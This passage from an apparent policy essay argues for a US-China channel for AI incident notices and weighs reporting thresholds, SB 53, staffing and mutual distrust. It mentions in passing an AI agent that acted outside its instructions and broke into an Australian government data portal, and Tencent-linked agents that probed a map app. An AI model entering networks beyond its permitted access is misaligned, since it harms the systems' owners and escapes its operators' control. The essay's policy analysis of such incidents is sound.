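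Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche said it was unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that a similar intrusion was not deliberate. A channel between the two governments would let them send that assurance, but it would not ensure that it arrived in time. The company first has to notice what its agent did and tell its own government, and officials then have to decide to tell a foreign one. The channel shortens only the last step. If the company kept the incident to itself for most of the 84 days, even a good hotline would have saved Australia very little time.

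Useful notification therefore starts with requiring developers to report incidents to their own government. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Under such a rule, if OpenAI had discovered the Australian intrusion within a week, its report would have been due within about three weeks of the event. But the law counts a loss of control as critical only if it causes death or injury, so an agent's intrusion into a data portal would probably not qualify. The law also doesn't require anyone to tell a foreign government.

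The threshold for an international notice should be different. One sensible rule would be to report whenever an AI system acting outside its instructions has entered a government, military or infrastructure network in the other country, even if it did no damage. This would cover the Australian case but exclude minor ones, such as an agent that read too many pages of a public website. Staff who receive hundreds of trivial notices will stop reading them carefully. An initial notice could be due within 24 hours of discovery, with a fuller account weeks later.

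Someone competent also has to read the notice. Bessent and He are senior enough to speak for their governments, but they can't compare server logs themselves. Each country would need a small office, staffed at all hours by people who understand AI agents, know which companies to call, and can reach military commanders quickly. If the channel is placed under trade talks, a government that suspends those talks over tariffs or chips might also cut off the warnings it relies on.

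Companies will report less if a report exposes their secrets or brings punishment from abroad. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in the article published by Khaleej Times, that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". In October, outside investigators detected agents linked to the Chinese technology company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division replied that some agents had shown unintended browsing behaviour during tests of other companies' models, and that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting. Tencent gave this explanation only after outsiders detected the activity, much as the Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident only after Swedish instruments detected radiation.

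A notice can protect some secrets by leaving out the model's design and the agents' method. The victim still needs to know how to remove the agents and which machines they reached, and a skilled analyst could work out part of the method from this. A government would also be unlikely to report an accident in a secret military programme. So the channel would work best for commercial systems, which have caused the known incidents so far.

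### Doubts in Washington and Beijing

American officials have reason to doubt any Chinese promise they cannot check. In September 2015 Xi promised President Obama that China would not steal commercial secrets by hacking. Three years later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The two governments had arranged no inspections that might have settled the matter. Lines of communication can also fail. After the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

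Bessent has warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump is more worried about losing the American lead. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS News in November, but he did not want to put the country in "a deep second position". At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. This leaves room for a hotline and rules on conduct, but very little for limits on training.

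Beijing has its own reasons for suspicion. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) supports dialogue but accuses the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. The foreign ministry speaks of a "technological iron curtain". From this point of view, a limit on computing power could be a trap that keeps China in second place in the name of safety. The INF Treaty would have required China to give up most of its missile force, and a cap on AI at present levels would likewise be a greater sacrifice for the country that is behind.

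Chinese officials prefer rules that apply to everyone. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and talks with the United States are also welcome. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, later called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". An American official could see this as a way to constrain the leading AI power through an institution where China has many friends. The Chinese position could also reflect a sincere wish for rules that the United States did not write alone.

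Mutual suspicion is a poor reason to reject incident notices. A false notice would waste some of the receiver's time, and a true one would not require the sender to accept inspections or give up chips. The case for measuring each other's capabilities is weaker, because Emery-Xu and colleagues' model implies that revealing capabilities in a close and highly decisive race can make both sides take more risks. Even an incident notice reveals something about capability, since a government that admits its agents broke into a well-defended network also reveals what those agents can do.

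America's current lead in AI may be helping the talks. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in that lead gives him more freedom to approve discussions with China, though Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Chinese models caught up, an American president might be less willing to share anything about AI, and the two governments would then find it harder to agree on what counts as an incident and who should answer when the other side calls.
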